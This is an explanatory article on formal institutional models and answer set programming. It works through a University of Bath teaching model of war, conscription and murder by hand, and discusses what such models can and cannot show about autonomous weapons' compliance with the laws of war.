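# Testing whether autonomous agents keep the rules of war and killing with formal institutional models

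## What a formal institutional model is and what it can test

A formal institutional model is a set of rules written in a notation exact enough for a computer to work out, for any sequence of events, who kept the rules and who broke them. Researchers call these rules norms. Each norm states what an agent may, must or must not do, and an agent is any program, robot or simulated person that chooses its own actions. Much of this work was aimed at electronic markets and contracts, where programs from competing firms deal with one another and nobody can assume that someone else's program will follow the rules. The method also applies to war. A modeller can write down who may shoot, when a war exists and what counts as murder, as a small teaching model from the University of Bath does, and then have the computer work out what those rules allow.

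When a soldier shoots and kills a man, how the act is classified depends on the rules in force and the facts those rules make relevant. If a war exists and the man was an enemy fighter, the shot was lawful combat. If there is no war, the same shot may be murder, or it may be self-defence if the man was about to kill the soldier. The shot is physically the same in each case, so examining it alone cannot settle which it was.

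*Modelling Institutions using Answer Set Programming* (Hopton, 2009) repeats an example that goes back to the philosopher John Searle. When Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, did he pull a trigger, fire a gun, kill the Archduke or start the First World War? All of these seem to be fair descriptions of one event, but they are linked in different ways. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, and the bullet caused the death. The rules, however, make the killing a murder at the moment it happens, without any further physical process. *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, builds a logic around this difference between causing something and counting as it. *Specifying and Reasoning About Multiple Institutions*, by Cliffe, De Vos and Padget, sets out the model that the Bath group uses, in which "shoot somebody" is an observable event,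 "murder" is an institutional event, and the two happen simultaneously.

### Brute facts, institutional facts and the counts-as rule

Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, trace the terms "brute fact" and "institutional fact" to Searle's book *Speech Acts*. A brute fact holds whatever anybody thinks about it, while an institutional fact holds only because people accept rules that make it so. *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange between Smith and Searle (2003), gives the existence of the planet Earth as an example of a brute fact and the existence of Utah as an example of an institutional one. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, contrasts a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a twenty-dollar bill, which buys things only because people accept it as money.

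The counts-as rule, "X counts as Y in context C", joins the two levels. For example, a particular piece of paper (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). In *Governing Governance*, a doctoral thesis on how rules govern the making of other rules, King (2016) gives a military example in which a soldier's killing of a person who does not belong to an opposing army counts as murder.

Searle calls rules of this form constitutive, because they create the thing they mention. Regulative rules, such as "drive on the right", govern behaviour that would exist anyway. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala argue that constitutive rules reduce to regulative ones. Property, for instance, is on their account a pair of strategies: use the land if you occupied it first, and keep off if the other party did. Searle replies that a right of ownership doesn't follow from two instructions about who uses what,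 and that Hindriks and Guala add the right themselves when they summarise the instructions.

A modeller has a practical reason to write both sorts of rule, even without settling that argument. "Do not kill prisoners" forbids an act, while "Killing a prisoner counts as a war crime" creates an event that further rules, about arrest, trial or the loss of a command, can refer to. King adds that such concepts keep rules short, since a legislator can prohibit murder without listing every way a soldier might commit it.

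Smith's objection to the formula matters a good deal for war. He argues that the same thing may count as Y in one context and as something else in another, with neither context having priority. His example is a stretch of the Indo-Chinese border that India counts as Indian and China counts as Chinese. A sentry who shoots an intruder there has defended his country under one set of rules and killed a man in the man's own country under the other. A formal model can compute the verdict under each set of rules, but it cannot establish which set is right.

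### Power, permission and physical ability

Institutional power is the standing someone needs for their act to have its effect under the rules. It differs from both permission to perform the act and the physical ability to do so. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who brought the notion into computer science, analyse it as a kind of counts-as rule. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, by Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, attributes to them the example of a university department where a secretary's signature may count as the employer's.

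The standard example for distinguishing permission, institutional power and physical ability is a priest conducting a marriage. Artikis and Sergot quote it from the logician David Makinson in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*. A church instructs its priests not to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to raise their children in the faith. A priest who marries them without the promise lacks permission but has the power, so the marriage is valid, though he may face a penalty. Jones and Sergot add a priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony, and who therefore has the power but lacks the physical ability. Conversely, a passer-by may be able to recite the words of the service but has no power to marry anyone. Permission can also exist where no institutional power is involved. Sileno and colleagues give the example of smoking, which the rules allow in some places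 although lighting a cigarette requires no such power.

Sileno and colleagues observe that access controls on databases and web servers generally treat lacking permission for an act as the same thing as lacking the power to do it. This does little harm in a password system but would be a serious mistake in a model of war. Suppose a treaty forbids a head of state to declare war. If the modeller writes the ban as a loss of power, a declaration has no effect, so no war begins and the model can never contain a forbidden war. If the modeller writes it as a loss of permission, the declaration still takes effect, the war begins, people start to die in it, and the model records that someone broke a rule.

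### How a model turns events into violations

Cliffe and colleagues define a single institution as five components, $I = \langle E, F, C, G, \Delta \rangle$. $E$ is the set of events, both observable and institutional. $F$ is the set of fluents, facts that can become true or false over time. Some fluents describe the situation, such as "at war" or "A owns something". Others record the normative position:

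- pow(e): the institutional event e can take effect;
- perm(e): the event e may occur without a violation;
- obl(e, d, v): the event e must occur before the deadline event d, or else the violation v follows.

Under a ceasefire, for example, obl(withdraw, deadline, breach) would hold until the troops withdrew or the deadline passed. Whatever lacks permission is forbidden, so there is no separate fluent for "forbidden". $G$ contains the counts-as rules, which generate institutional events. $C$ contains the rules by which events switch fluents on and off, and $\Delta$ is the set of fluents that hold at the start.

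The computer processes one observable event at a time. It takes the current state, which is the set of fluents now true, and applies the counts-as rules whose conditions that state meets. It repeats this until no new events appear, since one generated event can generate another, as when a shot generates a killing and the killing generates a murder. An institutional action is generated only if the power for it holds. The computer adds a violation event when an event occurs without permission or a deadline arrives with an obligation still unmet. It then switches fluents on and off as $C$ directs and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is the next state, $S_{i+1} = TR(S_i, e_i)$, where $TR$ is the whole procedure. A trace is an ordered sequence of observable events together with the states it produces, and it is compliant if it generates no violation event.

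Cliffe and colleagues apply this to borrowing money. At the start an agent is permitted to take any action but has the power only to borrow. Borrowing creates a loan, the powers to repay and to leave, and the obligation obl(payback, leave, nonpay). An agent that then leaves without paying triggers the violation nonpay. Because the agent always had permission to leave, a check of permissions alone would miss the violation. In the printed rules, repayment also ends the power to leave, so if an agent borrows, repays and then tries to leave, the attempt has no effect. This may or may not be intended, and a reader can easily overlook it even though the model has only three actions and fits on half a page. A model with twenty fluents has more than a million conceivable states, which is why it makes sense to check them by machine.

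Two features of the definitions matter when modelling shooting. The first is that ordinary institutional actions need power to occur, while violation events do not. If a modeller declares murder as an ordinary action and forgets to grant the power for it, shots will never generate murders in the model, and its traces will omit murders they should record. The second is that the order of events stands in for the clock. *InstAL* (Padget, Elakehal and colleagues, 2016), which describes the Bath group's modelling language, explains that a single institution receives its external events in a strict order. If two soldiers fire at the same instant, the modeller must therefore enter their shots in the trace one after the other. If the first shot changes what the second shooter may do, the verdict can depend on which shot the modeller puts first.

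### Preventing a violation or detecting it

A designer who wants agents to keep a norm can make the forbidden act impossible, which is called regimentation. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes this as making some traces, or paths through the system, inaccessible. The designer can instead leave the act possible and respond when it happens, which *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) calls regulated enforcement. The usual tool for this is the sanction, which in the 2024 paper includes rewards for compliance as well as penalties.

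Prevention may well be the right choice for a weapon where it works, but it has drawbacks and limits. Hopton argues that a system in which every unpermitted act is impossible would be too restrictive for agents that are supposed to act on their own judgement, and *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting all actions is often difficult or impossible anyway. In markets that run on digital infrastructure, for example, the software can block an invalid transaction, but Sileno and colleagues point out that a fraud may take place partly outside the system, and then investigators mostly find it afterwards.

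A test can show that an agent breaks a rule only if the agent can still take the forbidden action, or if the tester at least logs each blocked attempt. Suppose engineers fit a simulated drone with a lock that makes it unable to fire at a hospital. A thousand missions will produce no shots at hospitals because the lock prevents them, even if the program that picks the targets tried to fire on every hospital.

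Detection in turn depends on somebody seeing what happened. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes that agents watch one another, to avoid the burden of running a separate monitor over a large system. Agents spend a token on each action and earn tokens for catching violations. If violations are accidental and don't benefit the violator, the scheme reaches an equilibrium in which the agents monitor every action and no violations occur. The paper treats deliberate violators, who profit from the breach, as a separate problem. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* deals with monitors that miss some actions and have to reconstruct them. A tester can read every event in a simulation from the program's memory, but a monitor on a battlefield may miss the events that matter.

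A violation event only records that a rule was broken. Padget and colleagues stress that their framework tracks the normative state and leaves the participants to handle violations. If nobody has written a rule about what follows a murder, or nobody acts on it, the model records the murder and the trace continues.

### The law behind the rules

Two bodies of law apply to killing in war, and a model has to keep them separate. The law on starting a war governs when a state may use force. The United Nations Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the authorisation of the Security Council. The law on conduct within a war, known as the laws of war or international humanitarian law (IHL), governs how the war is fought. It binds both sides equally, so a soldier can follow all of its rules while taking part in an illegal invasion, or commit war crimes while defending his own village.

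Three duties from the law on conduct matter most here. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) set them out in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as they apply to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants, and wounded or surrendering fighters from those still fighting, and to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

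Some of these duties are easier to model than others. Much of distinction fits a counts-as rule with a condition such as "the target is a combatant". Proportionality is harder because it depends on what the attacker expected. Two strikes with the same observable events can differ in law, and a model cannot separate them unless the modeller adds a fluent for the expectation and another for "excessive". Somebody then has to decide when "excessive" is true. Participants at a workshop of legal experts that Bruun and colleagues drew on argued that some rules require judgements in context that nobody can turn into technical indicators. Bruun and colleagues also report as well established that IHL applies to humans and not to machines. Saying that an autonomous weapon "breaks the laws of war" is therefore shorthand for saying that a person with legal duties should have prevented its conduct.

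### Three questions that a test can answer

People who say that they have tested whether a machine will obey the rules of war may mean any of three things.

They may have asked whether the rules themselves permit a bad outcome. Testing this requires only the rule set, an exact description of the outcome (say, a dead civilian and no violation event) and a search through the possible traces, without any agent. The Bath group does the search with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which each solution is one possible trace. One compliant trace that ends in the bad outcome proves that the rules as written permit it. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the search covers only finite time frames, as Padget and colleagues say of their own tool, and only the events that the modeller included.

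They may instead have asked whether a given agent breaks the rules in simulation. This test has to include the agent itself, in situations where it can break a norm and preferably has some reason to. The institutional model now serves as a monitor. Padget and colleagues describe evaluating it one step at a time to flag violations while the agents act. The evidence is statistical, because one run without a violation proves little about agents like those in Artikis and Sergot's work, whose internals are hidden and whose behaviour nobody can predict. Even 300 independent runs without a violation are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of about one in a hundred, which is high for a weapon that fires often.

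A count of simulated violations helps predict whether the agent will keep the rules in actual use, but only as far as the simulated conditions resemble the real ones. Autonomous weapons act on target profiles programmed beforehand, and Bruun and colleagues note that those who deploy them will not necessarily know the exact targets, place or time of the resulting use of force. The law still requires the people responsible to be able to foresee and limit the effects reasonably well. States and experts seem to agree that this takes some knowledge of how the system works and how it will interact with its surroundings, and that how much knowledge is needed depends on the context. So the evidence has to come from trials of the real sensors in realistic surroundings and from records of actual operations.

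An agent with a good record in simulation may still break the rules in the field if those sensors are wrong. In a simulation the programmer sets the fluent "combatant" to true or false, and the value is correct by definition, but in the field a camera and a classifier have to supply it. Smith, pressing Searle on the difference between counting as something and being it, imagines a man who murders a house-owner, buries her in the cellar and alters the registration documents. Everyone then counts him as the owner, although he is not. Similarly, a farmer counts as a combatant if the classifier takes his shovel for a rifle, although he is not one. If the weapon kills him, a model that relies on the classifier's label will generate no violation event.

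## The model of war, conscription and murder

De Vos and Padget (2008), in *CM30174 + CM50206 Introduction to Intelligent Agents*, the slides of a course at the University of Bath, describe a country that keeps swinging between war and peace with its neighbour. The two countries have agreed on some rules about shooting:

- In peace, a citizen of the first country who shoots a citizen of the second commits murder.
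- In war, a citizen whom the army has conscripted may shoot.
- A provoked country must start a war before it may shoot.

De Vos and Padget credit the lecture's material to two earlier papers. *Answer set programming for representing and reasoning about virtual institutions* (Cliffe, De Vos and Padget, 2007) showed how to translate an institution into a logic program whose solutions are the institution's traces. *Specifying and Reasoning About Multiple Institutions*, by Cliffe and colleagues, uses shooting and murder only to illustrate the two kinds of event, and its worked example is the loan.

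The war model has fourteen events, eleven fluents and nine rules, so a patient reader can run it by hand. Doing so shows how the model reaches each verdict, including several that someone who had read only the three English rules would not expect.

### The five parts

De Vos and Padget fill in each part of the definition $I = \langle E, F, C, G, \Delta \rangle$, beginning with the events $E$ and the fluents $F$.

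Five of the events are observable: shoot, startwar, declaretruce, callup and provoke. Two others, conscript and murder, are institutional actions, which happen only when the institution generates them. Each of the seven has a matching violation event, such as viol(shoot), for when it occurs without permission.

Only one of the eleven fluents, atwar, describes the situation. Seven are permissions, one for each observable event and each institutional action. Two are powers, pow(conscript) and pow(murder). The last is the obligation obl(startwar, shoot, murder), which means that startwar must occur before shoot, otherwise murder occurs.

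The model has no pow(startwar) because the Bath group attaches power only to events inside the institution, as Padget and colleagues note when they compare InstAL with a variant of it. So nobody in the model can lack the standing to start a war or declare a truce, and a modeller can restrict these acts only by withholding permission.

Seven consequence rules switch fluents on or off, and two counts-as rules generate institutional events:

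| Event | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| startwar | not at war | atwar begins |
| startwar | none | pow(conscript) begins |
| provoke | not at war | obl(startwar, shoot, murder) begins |
| conscript | none | perm(shoot) begins |
| declaretruce | at war | atwar ends |
| declaretruce | none | perm(shoot) ends |
| declaretruce | none | pow(conscript) ends |
| callup | none | counts as conscript |
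| viol(shoot) | none | counts as murder |

De Vos and Padget write the rule about provocation under the heading $C^{\uparrow}$, for fluents that begin, as

$$\langle \{\neg atwar\},\ provoke \rangle \rightarrow \{obl(startwar, shoot, murder)\}$$

and they put the effects of a truce under $C^{\downarrow}$, for fluents that end. An empty set in place of the condition means that the rule applies in every state.

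In the English version of the murder rule, a shot is murder because the countries are at peace. Under the formal rule, a shot counts as murder if it was a violation, and it was a violation if perm(shoot) did not hold. Peace affects the result only indirectly, because nobody can gain that permission without a war and a truce removes it.

At the start, the countries are at peace, nobody may shoot and nobody has the power to conscript. The printed initial state $\Delta$ contains perm(callup), perm(startwar), perm(conscript), perm(provoke), perm(murder) and pow(murder). It omits perm(declaretruce), although the state diagram on the next slide and the program later in the lecture both include it. The course slides from two years later, *CM30174 + CM50206 Introduction to Intelligent Agents* (De Vos and Padget, 2010), have the same list beside the same diagram.

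The omission of perm(declaretruce) from the printed list is almost certainly a slip, but it would change the verdicts. No rule in the model ever grants permission for a truce, so under the printed list every truce would generate viol(declaretruce), although it would still take effect and end the war. The two countries could still start wars as often as they liked without breaking a rule. Everything below assumes that perm(declaretruce) holds from the start, as in the diagram and the program.

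The entry perm(murder) is harmless, though it also looks like a slip. Permission here means only that the event generates no further violation event. An unpermitted shot has already generated viol(shoot) by the time it counts as murder. Without perm(murder), the same shot would also generate viol(murder), and a tester counting violations would count it twice.

The entry pow(murder) does real work, at least in the formal definition, since without it a shot in peacetime would still be a violation but would not count as murder. (The program in the slides omits the check on this power. The results are the same, since pow(murder) holds at the start and no rule ends it.)

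### From an observed event to the next state

When somebody observes an event while the institution is in state $S$, the computer first works out everything else that happens at the same instant. De Vos and Padget define a function $GR(S, E)$ that keeps the set $E$ of events so far and adds those that follow from the counts-as rules, the missing permissions and the missed deadlines in $S$. A missed deadline adds the event named in the third place of the obligation. The computer applies $GR$ repeatedly until a round adds nothing, which has to happen because $GR$ never removes an event and there are only fourteen to add. The result is the fixpoint $GR^{\omega}(S, \{e_{obs}\})$, where $e_{obs}$ is the observed event. In the war model, two rounds are always enough to find all the events, and no observed event generates more than two others.

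All the checks use $S$, the state before the event. For example, starting a war creates the power to conscript, but that power is not available until the next event.

Once the set of events is complete, the computer collects the fluents that begin, $INIT$, and those that end, $TERM$. Most of this is a matter of looking up the consequence rules for each event in the set, including the generated ones. Obligations have a rule of their own, which is part of the semantics and applies to every model. An obligation ends when the required event occurs, because somebody has met it, and it also ends when the deadline event occurs, because it is then too late. The next state is

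$$TR(S, e_{obs}) = (S \setminus TERM(S, e_{obs})) \cup INIT(S, e_{obs})$$

so every fluent that nothing has ended carries over. Logicians call this inertia. It saves the modeller from having to write rules such as "a shot does not end the war".

### Three traces by hand

The trace provoke, startwar, callup, shoot follows the English rules in the intended order. The countries begin at peace.

| Observed event | All events at that instant | Fluents that begin | Fluents that end |
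|---|---|---|---|
| provoke | provoke | obl(startwar, shoot, murder) | none |
| startwar | startwar | atwar, pow(conscript) | obl(startwar, shoot, murder) |
| callup | callup, conscript | perm(shoot) | none |
| shoot | shoot | none | none |

The provocation is permitted and no counts-as rule mentions it, so it generates no further events. It creates the obligation to perform startwar, because the countries are not at war. Startwar fulfils the obligation, begins the war and grants the power to conscript. Callup can now count as conscript, which it could not have done one step earlier, and conscript initiates perm(shoot). The diagram in the slides stops here, before anyone has fired. When someone fires, perm(shoot) holds and no obligation is outstanding, so the set of events contains only the shot. The trace has no violation event and no murder, so it is compliant.

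In the trace provoke, shoot, the country responds to the provocation by firing at once. After the provocation, the state contains the obligation but not perm(shoot). In the first round, the shot generates viol(shoot) because it lacks permission, and murder because it is also the deadline of the obligation. In the second round, the counts-as rule generates murder from viol(shoot), but murder is already in the set, so the model records one murder for two independent reasons. The final set is shoot, viol(shoot) and murder. The obligation ends because its deadline has passed, and the countries return to their initial state of peace with no obligation outstanding.

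In the trace startwar, shoot, starting the war brings about atwar and pow(conscript), but the army never uses this power to conscript anyone, so perm(shoot) never begins. The shot therefore generates viol(shoot) in the first round, and viol(shoot) generates murder in the second. Adding a provocation at the beginning does not change this result. In provoke, startwar, shoot, the country does what the third English rule demands, but its shot is still murder because the army has conscripted nobody.

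### The four reachable situations

The model has eleven fluents, each true or false, which gives $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ conceivable states, but very few of these can arise. Seven of the fluents never change, because pow(murder) and every permission except perm(shoot) hold at the start and no rule ends them. The other four, atwar, pow(conscript), perm(shoot) and the obligation, have sixteen combinations.

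The rules tie these four together. Startwar switches on both atwar and pow(conscript), a truce switches off both, and no other event affects either, so they are always true or false together. That leaves eight combinations. Perm(shoot) can begin only when somebody has the power to conscript, which means during a war, and the truce that ends the war ends the permission as well. Nobody may ever shoot in peacetime, and two more combinations disappear. Finally, the obligation begins only in peace and ends as soon as somebody starts a war, which rules out both wartime combinations that contain it. Four situations remain:

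| Situation | provoke | startwar | callup | shoot | declaretruce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | leads to peace after provocation | leads to war without conscription | no effect | violation and murder | no effect |
| Peace after provocation | no effect | leads to war without conscription | no effect | violation and murder; leads to peace | no effect |
| War without conscription | no effect | no effect | leads to war with conscription | violation and murder | leads to peace |
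| War with conscription | no effect | no effect | conscripts again, no change | lawful | leads to peace |

"No effect" means that the event occurs without a violation and leaves the state unchanged. Only seven of the twenty combinations of situation and event lead to a different situation.

The table gives the model's verdict on every trace, however long. To find it, a reader starts at "Peace" and follows the cells, one event at a time.

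Three of the cells contain a violation, which is viol(shoot) in each case. The modellers declared seven violation events, but six can never occur because the corresponding permissions never end. In particular, starting a war is always lawful in this model, even without provocation. The model has no equivalent of the United Nations Charter's limits on the use of force.

Callup in peacetime is an example of permission without power. Perm(callup) and perm(conscript) both hold, so a general who calls people up in peacetime breaks no rule. But pow(conscript) does not hold, so the model records his order without generating anything from it, and nobody is conscripted.

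Murder has no consequences either, because no rule is triggered by it. In three of the four situations, the state after a shot is the same as it would have been without one. The exception is peace after provocation, where the only change is that the obligation disappears. A tester therefore has to read the events as well as the final state to find out whether a trace contains any murders. In the trace startwar, shoot, callup, shoot, the first shot is murder, but it does not affect the permission to fire the second, which is lawful because it follows the call-up. Cliffe and colleagues explain that a modeller would add a penalty by writing a further consequence rule, triggered by the violation event, that creates an obligation or removes a permission.

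### The obligation that changes no verdict

The provocation rule does not affect which shots count as murder. Its obligation can hold only in "Peace after provocation", where perm(shoot) is always absent, so any shot is already a violation and counts as murder. Deleting the rule would not change the shots, violations or murders in any trace, though some states would contain fewer fluents.

The obligation also does not require a provoked country to go to war. Its deadline is the moment the country shoots, so a country that never shoots never breaches it. This fits the rule as worded in English reasonably well, since that rule requires a country to start the war before shooting and leaves it free to do nothing if it does not want to shoot.

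The rule would matter if someone changed another part of the model. Suppose a modeller deletes the line that ends perm(shoot) at a truce, perhaps because soldiers remain soldiers after a ceasefire. In the sequence startwar, callup, declaretruce, provoke, shoot, the permission from the call-up would then survive the truce, so the final shot would not generate viol(shoot). But the provocation would have created the obligation, with the shot as its deadline, so the model would still generate murder.

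That trace contains no violation event. Cliffe and colleagues allow the third place of an obligation to hold any institutional event, and De Vos and Padget put murder there, which is an institutional action and not a violation event. Because Perm(murder) holds, the murder does not generate viol(murder), so the trace counts as compliant by the usual test even though it contains a murder. This can't happen in the original model, where every murder comes with a viol(shoot), but it is a good reason to check for murders as well as violations whenever someone has edited the rules. Replacing murder in the obligation with a dedicated violation event, as the loan example does with nonpay, would make this breach visible as a violation.

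### Where the formal rules depart from the English

In *Specifying and Analysing Institutions in Multi-agent Systems Using Answer Set Programming*, a doctoral thesis from the same group, Cliffe (2007) warns that designers of complex systems may find it hard to tell whether a specification captures what they originally wanted. This difficulty already arises in the war model, even though the model is tiny.

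The most serious gap is that the formal events do not identify people. The English rule permits a citizen conscripted by the army to shoot, but in the model conscript is a single event with no person attached, and perm(shoot) is a single fluent. If the army calls up one baker, perm(shoot) begins, and from then on no shot is a violation, whether the shooter is the baker, his unconscripted neighbour, or any citizen of the enemy country, which has called up nobody. The label "war with conscription" in the table means only that at least one call-up has taken place since the war began.

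Shots have no target either. A conscript who fires at an enemy soldier, at a prisoner or at his own sergeant produces the same event, shoot, and the model treats all three cases the same way. It therefore cannot express the duty of distinction, which is to attack only military targets, so no agent in the model can break that duty. In peacetime, the formal rule is too broad. The English rule covers a citizen of the first country who shoots a citizen of the second, but the formal rule also counts it as murder when somebody from the second country shoots across the border, a man shoots his own brother, or a hunter shoots a deer. Both versions treat shooting someone as murder even if the victim survives.

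The English rules make shooting in peacetime murder and permit conscripts to shoot in war, but they do not cover a partisan who shoots in wartime without having been conscripted. They could be read as allowing the partisan to shoot, because nothing forbids it, or as prohibiting it, because nothing permits it. The formal semantics follows the stricter reading, since it treats every event that lacks permission as a violation, in every model. The rule that turns viol(shoot) into murder then makes the partisan a murderer. Neither country agreed to that in the English version, though it may well be what they would have wanted. It results from combining a general convention of the notation with a rule that, judging by the English version, the modellers wrote mainly with peacetime in mind.

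The model also gives a different result from the English rule when a soldier was called up before the current war began. In the sequence callup, startwar, shoot, a country raises its army in peacetime and then goes to war. Under the English rule the soldier may shoot, because the countries are at war and the army has called him up. In the model his shot is murder, because nobody had the power to conscript in peacetime and so his call-up had no effect. A veteran's shot is also murder in the sequence startwar, callup, declaretruce, startwar, shoot. The army called him up for the first war, but the truce cancelled perm(shoot) and nobody has called him up again. Both results arise because the English condition depends on a lasting fact, that this citizen is a conscript, and the model has no fluent for that fact. It stores only a permission to shoot, which can begin only during a war and always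 ends with it.

The model's provocation rule likewise leaves out participants. The English rule requires the provoked country to start the war. In the model, provoke does not identify the victim and startwar does not identify the attacker, so the obligation also ends if the provoker declares war first. Unlike the English rule, the formal rule creates no obligation when the provocation happens during a war. This exception is sensible, since a country can hardly start a war that is already under way.

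The notation would allow a model without these limits. Cliffe and colleagues attach an agent to each event in their loan model, as in borrow(a), and the 2010 slides include an auction whose events name the auctioneer and the bidder. A modeller could write conscript(a) and shoot(a, b) in the same style and give each citizen a separate permission. But with ten citizens in each country, permissions for shots in one direction across the border would take a hundred fluents instead of one, and the table of situations would be too large for a reader to work out by hand.

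## Searching every sequence of events for permitted routes to a bad outcome

A computer can do the search when doing it by hand is impractical. The Bath group translates its models into answer set programming (ASP) and gives them to a solver, a program that finds every solution to a set of logical rules, in this case every trace. A tester describes a bad outcome, adds the condition that nobody breaks a rule, and sees whether any traces remain. Cliffe, De Vos and Padget (2009), in *Modelling normative frameworks using answer set programing*, add that software agents taking part in an institution can consult the same program to find out its norms.

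### How answer set programming works

An ASP program is a list of rules of the form `head :- body`, meaning the head holds if everything in the body holds. A rule with no body is a fact. A rule with no head is a constraint, which eliminates any solution in which its body holds. As Hopton explains, `not p` means that nothing in the program establishes p, which is weaker than knowing p to be false. ASP has a separate symbol for the stronger claim, but the war model never uses it.

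Here is a program with one fact and one rule:

```
shot.
violation :- shot, not permitted.
```

A solution, or answer set, is a set of statements that passes a test devised by Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz. To test a guessed set, we first delete every rule that applies `not` to a statement in the set. We then delete the remaining `not` conditions, since the set satisfies them, and derive everything that follows from the rules that are left. The guess is an answer set if the derived statements are exactly the ones in the guess.

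The guess {shot, violation} doesn't contain "permitted", so the second rule becomes `violation :- shot`. The program then yields shot and violation, which matches the guess, so the guess passes. With the guess {shot, permitted}, the second rule disappears and the program yields only shot, so the guess fails. Ordinary logic would accept this second guess because it makes both lines of the program true. ASP rejects it because no rule supports the conclusion that the shot was permitted, and this is the behaviour a modeller of norms wants.

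A program can have several answer sets or none. The pair `war :- not peace` and `peace :- not war` has two, one containing `war` and the other `peace`. The single rule `war :- not war` has none, because the derivation contradicts either guess about `war`. A modeller can also write a choice rule, with the head in braces, which lets the solver include or omit a statement.

Rules may contain variables, written with capital letters. Before solving starts, a program called a grounder replaces each such rule with all its concrete instances. The Bath tools that Hopton worked with used LParse for grounding and Smodels for solving.

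### The war model as a logic program

The translation adds time as a series of instants. De Vos and Padget give the war program four instants, i0 to i3, which allows three observable events because each event moves the institution from one instant to the next. The statement `holdsat(P, T)` means that fluent P is true at instant T, and `occurred(E, T)` means that event E happens at instant T.

One part of the program is the same for every institution. Leaving out the conditions that declare what type of thing each variable stands for, its central rules are:

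```
holdsat(P, U) :- holdsat(P, T), not terminated(P, T), next(T, U).
holdsat(P, U) :- initiated(P, T), next(T, U).
occurred(viol(E), T) :- occurred(E, T), not holdsat(perm(E), T).
occurred(V, T) :- holdsat(obl(E, D, V), T), occurred(D, T).
```

The first two rules carry fluents forward and add new ones. The third creates a violation whenever an event happens and nothing establishes permission for it. The `not` in this rule produces the strict reading, under which the partisan in the previous section counts as a murderer. The fourth deals with missed obligations, and two more remove obligations that have ended.

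The common part also generates the traces. A choice rule lets the solver pick any set of observable events at every instant except the last. With five events, there are 32 possible sets at each of three instants, or 32,768 combinations. Two constraints then require at least one event per instant and forbid more than one, which leaves $5^3 = 125$ traces.

The other part of the program is specific to the war model, and it has one rule for each row of the model's table of rules. The row in which callup counts as conscript becomes

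```
occurred(conscript, T) :- occurred(callup, T), holdsat(pow(conscript), T).
```

The slides' general template for such rules appears to contain a mistake. It tests for power over the generating event, here callup, but the formal definition requires power over the generated event. Nobody in the model ever has power over callup, so a modeller who followed the template exactly would produce a model in which the country can never conscript anyone. The war program tests the correct power.

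De Vos and Padget state a theorem about the complete program: the traces of length $n$ and the answer sets correspond one to one. This holds because the rules fix every generated event and every later state once the solver has selected the observable events. A tester who has gone through all the answer sets has therefore gone through all the traces of that length and no others. The theorem does not guarantee that the rules capture what the modeller meant, since the program with the faulty template would also have exactly 125 answer sets.

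### Predicting, explaining and planning

Prediction and postdiction are two of the three standard problems Hopton distinguishes. In prediction, the tester knows the starting state and the events and wants the result. For example, if the countries start at peace, the events startwar and callup lead to war with conscription. In postdiction, the tester knows the events and the result and wants the starting state. If a shot leaves the countries at peace with no obligation outstanding, they were at peace beforehand, but the tester can't tell whether a provocation was pending.

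A tester can also ask which histories fit what is known. Suppose an investigator knows that exactly three events took place and that the last was a shot. If the shot was lawful, only one history fits, startwar followed by callup. If it was murder, 24 of the 25 possible histories fit. (These numbers, and the other counts for the war model below, come from working through the table of four situations by hand. The slides contain no counts.)

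In planning, the tester fixes the start and the goal, and the solver finds the events that connect them. If the goal is to have permission to shoot after three events, eleven traces reach it. Two of these, `shoot, startwar, callup` and `startwar, shoot, callup`, include a murder, because the query didn't exclude it. To find only permitted routes, the tester has to add to the query the condition that no violations occur.

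De Vos and Padget's sample query selects traces in which the obligation to start a war exists at some point. Fifty of the 125 traces qualify.

### A language for queries

Designers who write such queries directly in ASP have to know how the translation works internally. Hopton designed a language called InstQL so that they wouldn't need to. Hopton, Cliffe and colleagues (2010) published it in *InstQL* as a companion to InstAL, which by itself had no tools for checking a finished model.

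InstQL has two basic expressions. `happens(e)` is true if event e occurs at some instant, and `holds(f)` is true if fluent f is true at some instant. The word `while` ties expressions to the same instant, `after` puts them in order, and `after(3)` sets them exactly three instants apart. A query for a shot that is not murder takes one line:

```
constraint happens(shoot) while not happens(murder);
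```

The translator turns this into a rule that matches any instant with a shot and no murder, and a constraint that discards every answer set without such an instant.

Negation is a trap. A tester who wants only traces free of murder might write `constraint not happens(murder)`. Hopton warns that this asks for some instant at which the event does not occur. In the war program every trace has one, because nothing ever happens at the final instant. The query would let through all 125 traces, including the one in which people shoot three times in peacetime. The correct version gives the condition a name first and then negates the name:

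```
condition killing: happens(murder);
constraint not killing;
```

This leaves 65 traces.

Hopton also relates InstQL to linear temporal logic, which engineers use to state how a system should behave over time, with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". InstQL can express a restricted form of this logic. Hopton's first definition of "f until e" rejected a history if f was false before any occurrence of e, when only the first occurrence should count. For example, a history might begin during a war and continue with the events declaretruce, startwar, declaretruce. The country was at war until the first truce, but the faulty definition rejects the history because the country was also at peace for a time before the second truce. Hopton fixes this by adding a fluent that records whether e has already happened.

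In the restricted logic, "eventually" and "always" apply only to single events or fluents. A tester can state that murder never happens, but not that a truce eventually follows every provocation, because that requires putting "eventually" inside "always".

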